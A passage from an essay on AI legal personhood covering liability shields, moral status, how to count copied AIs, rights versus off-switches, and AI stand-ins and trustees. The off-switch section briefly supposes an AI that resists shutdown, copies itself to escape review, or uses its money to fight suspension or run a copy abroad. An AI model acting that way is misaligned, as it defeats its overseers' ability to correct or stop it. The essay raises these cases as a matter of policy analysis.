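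Novelli considers this objection "fairly well-founded" but points to the car industry, where customers want safe cars and the law requires certified safety devices. That is a fair point about markets in general, but carmakers also face lawsuits over defective cars, so their record doesn't show how they would behave behind a liability shield. Chesterman fears that AI personhood would let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts", and Brakel expects firms to set up AI entities for their riskiest decisions and let them fail.

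### Zucca's model of many small entities

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modelled how such a shield would change incentives, as described in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when it is compatible with efficient care, meaning that people take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

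The first problem is that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many entities with little money in each. Suppose a firm has 100 robots and the law requires €1 million of capital per robot. A single company would hold €100 million, so it could pay in full if one robot caused an explosion that did €50 million of damage. If the owner instead put each robot into its own entity with €1 million, the total capital would be the same and the firm would still meet the legal requirement, but the victims could claim only the €1 million held by the entity whose robot caused the explosion.

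| | One company with €100 million | 100 entities with €1 million each | 20 entities with €5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | €50 million | €1 million | €5 million |
| Victims lose | Nothing | €49 million | €45 million |
| Owner has left | €50 million | €99 million | €95 million |

The last column illustrates Zucca's finding that the owner keeps most of the liability shield even with a few robots in each entity. A rule against putting each robot in its own entity would therefore not help much.

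Splitting the firm also makes an accident more likely. Suppose a €100,000 sensor upgrade would cut the yearly chance of the explosion from 2% to 1%. The upgrade would prevent €500,000 of harm a year on average, so the single company would buy it. The owner of the 100 entities would save only €10,000 a year on average, because an explosion would cost that owner at most €1 million.

Human owners have long used this trick. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was injured by a taxi whose owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. The case weakens Novelli's suggestion that courts could deal with insolvent AI systems by piercing the veil. It is also a problem for *How to Count AIs* (2026), which favours ordinary limited liability for humans who own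 AI-run corporations because companies are the closest comparison. An AI could handle the paperwork for thousands of entities, which would make the trick much easier.

### One defect in every robot

Splitting the firm causes no problem if the damage is spread evenly. If each of the 100 robots caused €500,000 of damage, every entity could pay. Zucca's second problem arises when many entities use the same AI model and a single defect in it causes more harm than all of them together can pay for.

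Suppose there is a 1-in-250 chance each year that a defect makes each of the 100 robots cause €5 million of harm on the same day. The harm would total €500 million, but the entities have only €100 million, so the victims would be left €400 million short. Merging the entities into one company would not help, because the company would run out of money too.

A shared defect would also make the robots much harder to insure. Accidents cost an average of €20,000 per robot per year, or €2 million for all of them. If the robots failed independently, an insurer with modest reserves could pay for the occasional €5 million accident out of premiums. If a shared defect made them all fail on the same day, the insurer would need 250 years of premiums to cover the claims.

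A shop that uses a robot cannot repair the model, so the developer's incentives matter most. Zucca argues that under current rules, developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. Suppose a developer could remove a defect by spending €500,000 a year on testing.

| What the developer would owe after the failure | Average yearly saving from the testing | Would it pay for the testing? |
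|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | No |
| 5% of what the entities cannot pay | €80,000 | No |
| Everything the entities cannot pay | €1.6 million | Yes |
| All the harm | €2 million | Yes |

The 5% comes from Zucca's comparison with securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Because the lender might then stop checking its borrowers, regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. A developer whose model runs in thousands of entities resembles the lender, and the victims resemble the investors, except that the victims never agreed to take the risk and could not price it. Zucca acknowledges that the 5% rule has a different purpose, and uses it to show how far existing practice is from what AI entities would need.

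For the developer to take efficient care, it would have to bear nearly all the loss that the entities could not pay, or the full harm if nobody could observe its safety work. In the example, testing would save the entities an average of €400,000 a year, so they would pay up to that much more for the model if they could see that the testing had been effective. Adding the developer's own saving of €1.6 million gives €2 million, the full value of preventing the harm. If the entities could not tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, they would not pay extra. The developer would still do the testing, because the €500,000 cost is less than its own saving. But if the testing cost €1.8 million a year, a developer liable only for what the entities could not pay would skip it, even though it would prevent an average of €2 million of harm a year. A developer liable for all the harm would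 do the testing.

Zucca's third problem concerns capital rules. Insurance regulators' 99.5% standard requires an insurer to have enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the only risk were a defect that causes a loss once in 250 years, the rule would require no capital, so removing the defect would not lower the developer's capital requirement.

Zucca's claim about developers is least convincing for physical injuries in Europe, where the new directive makes sellers liable without fault. It is more convincing for financial losses. Legislators could also make entities harder to create, as Delaware's draft does by requiring a committee's approval and minimum capital.

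### What personhood adds once the scheme is repaired

Supporters of AI personhood can answer that all these problems have remedies, and Zucca agrees. The law could add up liability across the entities one owner controls, so the victims of the explosion could reach the full €100 million. It could make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold enough capital to pay. Regulators could judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent. Compulsory insurance could cover much of the remaining risk, though covering the shared defect would probably require a very large insurer or a government guarantee.

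These changes could protect victims fairly well. But the first remedy removes the separation between the owner's entities, and the second makes the developer pay the largest bills. The law would grant a liability shield and then remove most of it. Legislators could protect victims just as well by making owners and developers liable in the first place.

The repaired scheme would still have some practical advantages. Ines could look the robot up in a register and know whom to sue, and the owner's other creditors could not take the money set aside for her. People injured by cars already have similar advantages, though cars are not legal persons. Cars have registration numbers and compulsory insurance, and in the EU an injured cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. A trust could also keep money for victims out of the owner's bankruptcy.

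Personhood would be more useful when an AI has no owner. Leibo and colleagues argue that it could then create a target for sanctions, and give the example of an AI that outlives its owner and pays for its own servers. There may be no employer or insurer to sue, and the developer may have gone out of business. Even so, a court might only need the power to seize the AI's money. Maritime courts can already arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach, and the ship does not have to own anything. Personhood would make it easier to identify the defendant and appoint someone to speak for it, but it would not help Ines if the AI kept its bitcoin in a wallet that no court could reach.

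Legislators could also prevent most of these cases by requiring every AI that handles money or operates in public to have a named, insured human or company that is liable for it. An AI that evaded this requirement would also be unlikely to register as an electronic person. Some American states have passed laws that keep liability with humans.

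## The argument from moral status, and the problem of counting AI persons

The argument from moral status is about what humans might owe an AI for its own sake, whereas the arguments from cooperation and from liability would apply even to an AI that felt nothing. A being whose existence can go well or badly for it should have legal protection. Some AI systems may become such beings, so the law should be ready to recognise them.

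A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Hardly anyone denies that humans do, or that dogs do to some degree, but people disagree about AI. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers systems that might be persons but might also fall far short of personhood. Suppose rescuers at a burning data centre can save either a technician or two such systems. If they save the systems and the systems feel nothing, a human has died for the sake of software. If they save the technician and the systems were persons, two persons have died instead of one. Schwitzgebel thinks AI development might soon force people to make such choices.

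*Debatable AI Persons* advises against creating AI systems whose personhood is debatable. It then considers five ways to treat one that exists anyway: no rights, full rights, rights like an animal's, rights weighted by the probability that it is a person, and a patchwork of some rights without others. Weighting by probability would work badly for property, because it would make little sense for an AI with a one-in-five chance of being a person to own a fifth of its savings. A patchwork is more practical, since legislators could forbid cruelty to an AI without giving it the right to own property.

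### From protection to property

Dogs already have this sort of protection. Alexander and colleagues point out that animals remain legal objects wherever laws protect them, because those laws put duties on humans without giving animals legal personality. They think legislators could protect the welfare of AI systems in the same way. Companies can also act, and Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, mention that Anthropic recently banned abusive behaviour towards its models. The ban may spare Claude some harm, if Claude can suffer, but it does not let Claude own property. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also distinguishes the question of which legal rights AI persons should have from the question of whether AI systems that are not persons should have protections like those of animals.

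The argument from moral status supports property rights only if an AI also has interests it can't protect without owning things. An AI that suffers when users abuse it needs a rule against abuse. An AI that wants to keep running needs servers and electricity, and a law against deleting it would help little if nobody had to pay for them. But legislators could make its owner pay, as they make people feed their dogs, or someone could leave money in trust for it, as some Americans do for their pets. The AI would need its own property only if it couldn't rely on anyone to hold money for it, or if making its own choices were part of what was good for it. Either might be true of a very human-like AI, but neither follows from the capacity to suffer alone.

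It is easier to argue that nobody should own such an AI, because if it were a person in the full sense, owning it would be slavery. But a being that nobody owns may still own nothing, like a newborn with no property.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reject the argument at an earlier step. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. This would be too strong as a claim about law, because legislators have given rights to companies and a river. It is more plausible as a claim about rights that a being has for its own sake, but then it depends on whether a machine could ever have experiences.

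*Tool or Colleague?* is more useful on the history of the debate. It notes that when Christopher Stone proposed legal standing for trees and rivers in 1972, he treated standing as a device people could use to put their environmental values into practice. Many supporters of AI personhood argue instead from how AI systems behave to what the law must do, and they can mistake unpredictable output for a will. The warning is fair, since dice are also unpredictable but have no will. Guide dogs suggest that people can treat the same thing as both a tool and a colleague, contrary to the philosopher Mary Midgley's view, which the essay endorses. Handlers rely on their dogs as working aids and still owe them decent treatment, though not wages.

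### Object, company or person

Alexander and colleagues argue for AI personhood without assuming that any AI will be conscious. They want the law to be coherent, and they expect people to ask for things that make no sense if an AI is an object, such as marrying a companion robot, leaving it an inheritance or setting it free. They judge three legal categories by their coherence: object, fictional person (such as a company) and non-fictional person. Only the last comes with rights that a government cannot withdraw when they become inconvenient. For humans, these include life, due process, freedom from slavery and freedom of conscience.

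Alexander and colleagues think present systems should be classed as objects, but that the company model would fit badly if future systems became very human-like. Suppose Leo inherits Helen's system, comes to think of it as one of the family, and forms a company for its benefit. The company can own a house, but the system is still an object that Leo can sell or wipe. They compare this to a grandfather and his art supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather, and he can control the business because he was already a person. The AI would have no right to control the company that bore its name. Under Delaware's draft it could manage the company, but the owner could still retrain it or close the company.

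They also object that if an AI deserved freedom from slavery, it would be wrong for a court to be able to end that freedom by dissolving a company. A company also lacks some of the rights that a human-like AI would most need, such as liberty. Giving companies those rights would create other problems. For instance, if companies could vote, anyone who controlled several would get several votes.

These are good reasons not to rely on a company to protect an AI from its owner, but much weaker reasons not to use a company to hold an AI's money. Governments tax and confiscate the property of humans too, and property is not on Alexander and colleagues' list of rights that governments cannot withdraw. Even an AI that deserved full personhood could keep its savings in a company, as Mary the vet does with her practice. Alexander and colleagues accept that AI persons could take part in companies.

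Legislators would still have to decide which systems qualify. Alexander and colleagues report near agreement among philosophers that a being is a person if it is both sentient (able to feel) and able to act on moral reasons, but much less agreement about a being with only one of these abilities. They find the 1951 Refugee Convention encouraging because its drafters disagreed deeply about what made someone a refugee, yet settled on a definition that officials have now applied for 75 years. The comparison shows that an imperfect test can be workable, but officials interviewing refugees know how many people they are assessing, which may be unclear with AI systems.

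### Consciousness and a lasting self

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), consciousness researcher Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose both routes to personhood. They argue that an AI could deserve the kind of personhood humans have only if it had a unified, lasting conscious life that could feel good or bad. They do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they think the architecture of present neural networks makes it unlikely.

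Hoel (2025) had already made an argument of this kind in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, which begins with how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They apply the theory to the workings of a brain or machine to predict what it is experiencing, then compare the prediction with its reports and behaviour. A table that paired every possible prompt with a particular language model's answer would behave exactly like the model, although it would only look answers up.

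If a theory implies that a language model is conscious but that a fixed table with the same behaviour is not, its conclusion changes while the behavioural evidence stays the same, and Hoel counts it as refuted. If the theory implies the same conclusion for anything that behaves the same way, it only restates the behaviour, and no experiment could count against it. Hoel concludes that no testable and informative theory could show present language models to be conscious, and therefore that they are not. The argument does not apply to humans because they never stop learning, so a fixed table cannot replace them. By contrast, a language model's weights stay the same while people use it.

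The weak point is the step from "no testable theory could find it conscious" to "it is not conscious". A model might have experiences that science could never confirm. The argument may also stop applying as AI develops, because Hoel accepts that models able to learn continually might escape it. *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (Hoel, 2026) proposes building networks that are as unlikely as possible to be conscious. In it, Hoel concedes that the case for AI consciousness has "objectively gotten stronger in the past year", partly because of new studies and changes in architecture.

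In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) goes further and argues that no AI could ever be conscious, because anyone can copy software, reset it and run it again, whereas a living thing changes irreversibly. Humans have no backups, but if someone invented a machine that duplicated them, the duplicates would presumably still feel pain. Belrose is right to ask how anyone would weigh the interests of different AIs against each other, since beings that are easy to copy are hard to count. But being easy to copy is much weaker evidence that a being feels nothing.

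Further tests may not end the dispute. Naaman and Pasquale argue that an experiment can measure an AI's abilities, but deciding whether those abilities amount to consciousness will always require interpretation. If they are right, legislators will have to decide while experts still disagree.

Hoel and Aguirre's other argument would hold even if present AI systems were conscious. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, says that these systems would still lack the "right kind of consciousness" for personhood. Advanced AI increasingly works as a swarm. Suppose a system splits a tax audit among 300 copies, each of which feels something for ninety seconds and then stops. There would be 300 brief experiences, but perhaps no one who existed before the audit and would still exist afterwards to keep a promise or spend a fee.

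This argument works better against letting AIs own property than against protecting them from harm. Ninety seconds of agony would matter even if the sufferer had no future, so a ban on causing it would make sense, but owning a house for ninety seconds would be pointless. The argument does not apply equally to every AI. Helen's system has kept records for years and follows long-term plans. The law also lets a woman with severe amnesia keep her house, even though her mental history is broken too, but her body determines which person she is, and an AI has nothing equivalent.

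### Ten thousand copies and one bank account

Suppose a country lets AI persons own property. One model runs as 10,000 copies, and their joint earnings of $1 million sit in one bank account. The company that operates the model deletes 9,000 copies and retrains the other 1,000. Who owns the account now depends on what the law counts as one AI.

| What counts as one AI | Owner at first | Owner after the deletions | Owner after the retraining |
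|---|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | One model | The same model | Nobody, unless the new model inherits |
| A running copy | 10,000 copies, with $100 each | 1,000 copies, with $100 or $1,000 each | The same 1,000, if they survive retraining |
| A persona | One character | The same character | The same character, if enough of it remains |
| An entry in a register | The registered entity | The registered entity | The registered entity |

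If a set of weights is the owner, the deletions do not affect ownership, just as a novel survives when a publisher pulps 9,000 copies. Retraining changes the weights, so on a strict reading a ten-minute update would end one legal person and create another. An AI that owed money could escape its debts by having someone retrain it slightly. If the operator had saved the old weights, the original owner would still exist and the 1,000 working copies would have no claim to the money. A looser rule could let each new version take over its predecessor's property and debts, but a court would then have to decide how much change was too much.

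If each running copy counts as a person, the money has 10,000 owners, and deleting a copy counts as a death. Common law has two main ways for people to own something together. In a tenancy in common, each share passes to its owner's heirs. The deleted copies probably had no heirs, so their $900,000 might go to the state. In a joint tenancy, the survivors take a dead owner's share, so each remaining copy would have $1,000. Every copy would then profit from the deletion of the others, and the operator would decide which copies profited by choosing which ones to delete. It is also hard to define a single copy. Alexander and colleagues note that one instance may draw on servers in different cities or countries, and it may exist only for one short conversation.

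A persona is a stable character with its own memories, aims and commitments, such as Luna, the manager of Andon Market. Treating each persona as one person comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "the same person", and it could give an AI something like the lasting self that Hoel and Aguirre require. Luna would still be the same character after learning new tax rules, but might not be if retraining replaced its goals. But personas are easy to fake. A rival could train a different model to talk like Luna, remember what Luna remembered and ask the bank for Luna's money. Imitations of particular humans raise the same difficulty. Copies are also a problem, because if the operator retrained 600 as lawyers and 400 as nurses, both groups could have an equally good claim to be the original.

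Registration avoids nearly all of this. The account belongs to, say, AI No. 512, and the owner stays the same as copies are added or removed, just as a company stays the same when employees come and go. The rules of the register can specify what happens after an update. If two systems merge, the surviving system can take over both sets of debts, as merged companies do. Creditors know whom to sue. For bank accounts this is clearly the best of the four options, though whoever controls the entry in the register will in practice control the money.

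Registration works so well for fictional persons, such as companies, because the register creates the owner and does not have to discover who it is. It does not suit a being that deserves protection for its own sake. Alexander and colleagues suggest giving non-fictional AI persons an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. A birth certificate records a baby whom everyone can already see, but before an official could issue an existence certificate to an AI, someone would have to decide whether the person was the model, the copy or the persona.

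The law could count AI persons one way for property and another way for protection. If each copy can suffer, deleting 9,000 of them may be 9,000 serious wrongs, even though AI No. 512 still has its million dollars. The same deletions may harm nobody if only the model as a whole has interests, and a register of owners cannot show which is the case.

Copying would cause more trouble with rights that everyone has equally. Hoel points out that if AI systems could vote, their clones would soon outnumber human voters. Ownership is safer because 10,000 copies of an AI with $1 million still have only $1 million between them. But some tax benefits go to each person. With a tax-free allowance of $10,000 per person, 10,000 copies could earn $100 million a year without paying income tax. Counting by registration would prevent this only if registration was difficult or expensive. Otherwise an owner could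 register each copy separately, much as the owner in Zucca's model put each robot in its own company.

### Rights and the off-switch

Hoel also argues that giving rights to AI systems inevitably means losing control of them, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Others fear that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon name Yuval Noah Harari, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark as prominent people who have recently voiced this fear.

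In reply, they distinguish an off-switch, which suspends the system and saves its weights and current state so that someone can restart it, from a kill-switch, which deletes it permanently. They argue that under American law an AI could be a natural person, with something like a right to continued existence, and still have to carry an off-switch, because the law already has procedures for balancing rights. A health officer, for example, can confine a traveller who carries a dangerous infection, although the traveller has done nothing wrong. A suspended AI may well lose less than the traveller, since it could resume exactly where it stopped. Regular safety reviews would determine whether it had to stay off, and a trusted AI, such as Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", could carry them out.

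Alexander and Simon add that critics should compare this with shutdown under a system without rights, where a powerful AI might resist. They do not want rights for present language models, and they do not recommend building systems that would deserve them. They say a ban on building such systems may be the best plan, but lawyers should have another plan ready in case someone builds one anyway.

The reply is convincing on the narrow legal question, because a right to exist need not include a right to run without interruption. In practice, though, a system that is copying itself onto other computers might escape before a judge could review the case, so officials would need the power to suspend it first and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts accept this order in some emergencies, but a later hearing would reassure the AI only if it trusted humans to restart it after a ruling in its favor.

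Suspension might also never end. If reviewers found the system too dangerous every year for fifty years, its right to exist would guarantee only that its file stayed on a disk. The obvious alternative is to correct the fault and restart the system, but correction usually means retraining. If a person is a set of weights, retraining destroys that person, and if a person is a persona, changing its goals may do so too. Alexander and Simon's distinction between suspending and deleting a system doesn't settle which of the two retraining counts as. This question may matter more for safety than the off switch, because developers routinely correct their systems and rarely have to stop one for good.

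The counting problem also arises when authorities need to suspend an AI. Suppose one of the 10,000 copies breaks into a bank. If each copy is a separate person, the authorities may have to justify 10,000 suspensions, even though all the copies have the same weights and may share the same fault. If the model is one person, a single hearing would be enough to suspend them all, including the 9,999 that have done nothing wrong. Treating them as one person is safer, at least until someone has found the cause.

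Owning property would make an AI system harder to shut down in a way that a right to exist would not. While the system was suspended, its money could still pay lawyers to fight the suspension, or a company abroad to run another copy. A court could prevent this by freezing the system's account during the suspension. But someone would still have to pay its debts and manage its investments, and if its savings were gone when it was restarted, other AI systems would have less reason to submit to suspension. A human or company would therefore have to hold the property for the system, under a duty to return it.

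## What an AI stand-in for a human could and could not do in law

Helen's AI stand-in writes the way she does and manages her money, and after she dies her family might feel that it is still her. But resembling Helen, having authority to act for her and being her are separate matters, and resemblance alone would not let the system sell even her car.

### Likeness without authority

Two American court hearings in 2025 involved AI figures that spoke for a human. In one, in Arizona, the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021, played a video at the killer's sentencing. An AI likeness of Pelkey identified itself as AI and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister had written the script, though she said she was not ready to forgive the man herself. The judge praised the video and sentenced him to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested. Arizona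 already let victims' families address the court, so the right to speak belonged to the family and the likeness had no legal role of its own, though it may have made the speech more moving.

Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute in New York, had permission to play a video to an appeals court. A young man appeared on the screen and began to argue the case. One of the judges asked who he was, and when Dewald said he had generated the man with AI, she had the video stopped and told him she did not appreciate being misled. Dewald had wanted an avatar that looked like him but could not make one in time. A better likeness would have made the deception worse, and it would not have entitled the avatar to argue the appeal, because a lawyer's authority to speak for a client depends on a license and not on resemblance.

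Stand-ins can already fool people in writing. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes a chatbot that Strasser and other researchers made by training GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers with no background in philosophy did no better than chance at telling its answers from Dennett's, and even experts found it difficult. Dennett had consented on condition that no third party got access to the chatbot and that it did not outlive him, and the researchers deleted it after his death. He was generally critical of the technology and, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, suggested harsh sanctions for companies that create "counterfeit digital people".

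Being able to imitate a person or predict their choices does not give anyone that person's legal rights. The chatbot that passed for Dennett gained no claim on his royalties by doing so, and a man who can predict his wife's vote every time is still not entitled to cast it for her.

### Whether Helen could survive as software

A supporter of stand-ins might answer that a good enough copy of Helen would be more than a likeness. Karpus and Strasser take up this idea through the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds an exact copy somewhere else, with all her memories, wishes and habits. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because psychological connection is what matters in survival. Such connection comes in degrees, so in some cases the question "is this still the same person?" may have no answer.

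Karpus and Strasser apply this to digital replicas. A replica that kept everything about Helen's psychology, perhaps including consciousness, would continue nearly all of her, but nobody can build one. A more realistic replica would use a great deal of information about her but experience nothing, and they leave open whether it would continue any part of her. If psychological connection requires consciousness, the replica continues nothing of Helen, though it may carry her influence to other people, as a book does. If it does not, the replica continues at least a "sliver" of her. They admit that this may sound absurd, since by similar reasoning parts of Jesus might survive in his followers, and that some readers will reject the starting point because of it.

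Even a court that accepted all of this would have little reason to give the replica Helen's house. A sliver of a person is too easy to acquire to justify inheritance. On this view, a devoted reader of Parfit has a sliver of him, and nobody thinks the reader should inherit from him. Degrees of sameness also don't suit a land register, which needs one name. Karpus and Strasser expect that advanced replicas could fall into the range where there is no answer to whether they are the same person as the original.

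Helen's death would not by itself give her stand-in title to her house. She plainly owns the house while she is alive and the stand-in is running, and her death does not change the software. If it had no title before she died, only a rule about who takes a dead person's property could give it title afterwards, and the existing rules give the house to the people named in her will or to her relatives. Two copies of the software would also have equally good claims to be Helen, which is a problem for the argument that it becomes her once no better candidate is left.

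Karpus and Strasser argue that if a replica is closely enough connected to its original, the original has grounds to claim what the replica produces, and that a human who consented to the replica should also answer for what it does. They suggest that dead musicians' representatives might have an arguable claim to new songs that AI makes in the musicians' style. On that reasoning, whatever Helen's stand-in earned would belong to Helen, and after her death to her estate.

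### While Helen is competent

While Helen is well, her stand-in can do most of what she could do on a computer. It can order the boiler, renew a tenant's lease and move her savings, and these transactions bind her because she is using it as a tool. She is more exposed in one respect than when Omar acts for her. If Omar sold the house without her authority, the buyer could sue him, but if the stand-in did so, the buyer could pursue only Helen and perhaps the developer.

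Helen has to do some things herself, including voting, marrying and giving evidence under oath. The stand-in may draft her will, but she must sign it, usually in front of witnesses.

Karpus and Strasser recommend that a replica always disclose that it is digital and how strong its psychological connection to the original is. The first disclosure is easy, but they concede that the strength of the connection would be hard to work out. A bank would also have little use for that information. It would find it far more helpful to know that Helen had authorised payments of up to $5,000 and could withdraw that authority by telephone.

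### After she loses capacity

Suppose Helen develops dementia. Traditionally, an agent's authority lapses when the person who gave it can no longer make decisions. A durable power of attorney avoids this. In this document Helen, while still competent, chooses someone to go on managing her affairs. This person is called her attorney but need not be a lawyer.

The attorney generally has to be a legal person. Many American states have adopted a model statute, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which requires the attorney to be a "person" and defines the word to include companies but not software. In England, an attorney for property must be an adult human or a trust corporation. A document that named only the stand-in would therefore not appoint anyone, and Helen's family would probably have to ask a court to put someone in charge.

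If Helen names Ruth instead, Ruth can use the stand-in. The model statute requires Ruth to follow Helen's reasonable expectations as far as she actually knows them, and otherwise to act in Helen's best interest. If Ruth is unsure whether Helen would have gone on paying Leo's school fees, the stand-in could sort and summarise ten years of Helen's messages, which would be useful evidence. But if it predicted that Helen would have wanted to give half her money to a man she met last spring, Ruth would be foolish to treat that as permission. The model statute allows her to make large gifts, or delegate her authority, only if the document expressly says so. Ruth could leave the stand-in to run the accounts, but she would be responsible for the result.

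A greater practical danger is that nobody notices Helen's decline. Unpaid bills and strange purchases often alert a family to dementia, but a stand-in would go on paying the bills and answering messages in Helen's usual tone, perhaps for years after she could no longer authorise what it did or catch its mistakes. Once her family found out, they might challenge the contracts it had made in the meantime, and it would be very hard to establish when she had lost the ability to authorise them.

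### At death

Ruth's power ends when Helen dies, and so does any authority that Helen gave the stand-in. Helen's executor, who also has to be a legal person, then collects what she owned, pays her debts and taxes, and distributes the rest under her will. If Helen owned the stand-in's software and hardware, they become part of her estate, and the executor can switch them off. If she rented the stand-in from a provider, what happens to it depends on the contract.

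The statute protects an attorney who acts in good faith without knowing that the principal has died. Ruth could rely on this if she paid a plumber an hour after the death, before she heard about it. The stand-in is not an attorney, so the statute would not protect a payment it made the same afternoon, and the executor might have to decide whether to adopt the payment or try to get it back.

Helen's will might say that the stand-in should decide who gets what. A will can give a living person the power to choose among possible recipients, but software cannot hold a legal power. A court would probably disregard the clause and look for a fallback in the will. If Helen wants the system to have any influence over her fortune after her death, she needs a trust.

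### Could an AI be the trustee?

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, imagined how an AI might become a trustee. At first, software helps a human trustee buy securities, pay the beneficiaries and file tax returns. Later it invests better than humans do, so people who set up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice. One trustee can then look after thousands of trusts, spending hardly any time on each. Finally, someone decides the human is an unnecessary expense, or might steal, and names the program as trustee.

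Solum took seriously the objection that an AI trustee could not be held responsible. A careless trustee must make good the loss, and the program has no money. Solum answered that it could be insured, possibly for less than a human. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can put a program in prison. Solum replied that if punishment is meant to deter, a program incapable of stealing does not need it. He thought the answer was less clear if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but noted that the same problem arises with companies, which may still be trustees.

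The reply about stealing was stronger in 1992 than it is now, because Solum had in mind a program that only administered trusts. He allowed in a footnote that a more complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information from other AI systems. A system that can run a wealthy woman's affairs as she would have run them is one of these more complex AIs.

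The other objection was that trustees need judgement. Solum took an example from a standard American legal text, in which the terms of a trust require the trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, and a revolutionary government then repudiates the debt. A court would tell a human trustee to stop buying, but Solum imagined the program continuing to buy and treating the low prices as a bargain. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a beneficiary who needs income now and another who will get the capital later, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Careful drafting would avoid some of these problems, and a human could step in for others. For the rest, Solum thought the AI would need roughly human abilities, which no program then had. Language models can now discuss all these problems sensibly, so the objection is much weaker,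 though sensible discussion is weaker evidence of judgement than years of sound decisions.

Solum also thought that a human who stepped in for the hard decisions would not have been the real trustee all along. A family friend who manages a simple trust for twenty years is the trustee, even if everyone had agreed that a lawyer would replace her if there were a lawsuit. But he would not have let an AI serve if an unexpected lawsuit would leave the trust with nobody able to act. He also found no category of limited trustee in American law. Anyone who may run a simple trust may also run a complicated one, so allowing AI systems to run only simple trusts would require a new rule.

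A trustee owes loyalty to the beneficiaries, but Helen's stand-in is trained to want what Helen wanted. If she favored Leo and the trust requires fair treatment of all her grandchildren, a perfect copy of her would be a bad trustee because it would favor him too. Solum did not have to face this problem because his trustee was an expert system.

### A human trustee who must obey the AI

Helen can get much of what she wants through Solum's second stage, without any change in the law. She names Ruth as trustee, and the terms of the trust require Ruth to follow the stand-in's investment decisions. Solum thought this would probably be valid. Trustees normally may not delegate their main decisions, but the person who sets up the trust can waive that rule, and a trustee who uses a program is not delegating to another person. He also expected courts to become more accepting as the practice became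 common.

Many American states now have statutes on directed trusts, in which someone other than the trustee, the director, can give the trustee orders. Under the usual model, the trustee must obey unless doing so would amount to wilful misconduct, and the director takes on a trustee's duties and can be sued for bad orders. The director must be a legal person, so a clause that makes Ruth obey software resembles a directed trust without a director.

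Suppose the stand-in directs Ruth to put the whole fund into one start-up, which then fails. Leo sues Ruth, who says she followed the terms of the trust. In an ordinary directed trust Leo could sue the director instead, but here the only alternative is the software's developer, whose contract probably disclaims liability. A court might well refuse to excuse Ruth for this reason. Trust law does not let a trustee act in bad faith or with reckless indifference to the beneficiaries, whatever the terms of the trust, and Ruth could have asked a court to release her from the instruction, as in the case of the Russian bonds. A cautious professional trustee would therefore either decline the job or insist on a veto.

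Helen could put pressure on Ruth through a trust protector, a person with powers such as replacing the trustee or changing the terms. If the trust required the protector to dismiss any trustee who departed from the stand-in's advice, Ruth could not follow her own judgement against that advice without losing her fee. A protector could also act as a check on the stand-in, with authority to suspend it.

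Helen could also use the company wrapper here by choosing a company as the director and letting the stand-in make the company's decisions. Leo could then sue the company, though it might have very little money.

A purpose trust goes further because it has no beneficiaries like Leo. Helen might leave money to keep the stand-in running and carry out its plans. Where the law allows such trusts, someone has to be able to enforce them, and many states limit how long they last. Under a widely adopted model code, a court may also redirect money that exceeds what the purpose needs. That could defeat Helen's plan if the trust's only purpose were to pay for servers, which would cost a small fraction of her fortune. If the purpose were broader, such as supporting causes the stand-in selects, a court would have more trouble finding that the trust held too much money, but it might find the purpose too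 vague to enforce.

### Who can change the stand-in

Solum suggested that a court might treat the program as part of the terms of the trust. Helen cannot amend those terms once she is dead, but a provider may update its software every few months, and any update could change where her money goes. Freezing the program at her death would avoid that until the provider stopped supporting the old version.

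Zohny (2025) warns in *The specter of corporate necromancy* that companies that keep "digital doppelgängers" of the dead could go on exploiting them indefinitely. The risk is worse when the doppelgänger handles money. If the provider adjusted Helen's stand-in to favour the provider's own investment funds, Leo would struggle to tell this from a late change in his grandmother's taste.

The law on replicas of the dead mostly concerns their image. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes a 2020 New York law that gives performers a property right in realistic computer-generated performances, and a 2022 Louisiana law that lets people block unauthorised commercial use of their identity, including digital replicas, for fifty years after death. American law generally ends a person's privacy and reputation interests at death, while property interests can partly survive. The article argues that a right against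 digital revival should follow the property rules and be narrower than the rights of the living, with a time limit and the option to leave instructions in a will. Such a right might let Helen's heirs stop an advertisement that used her voice, but it would not determine who may retrain the system that advises her trustee.

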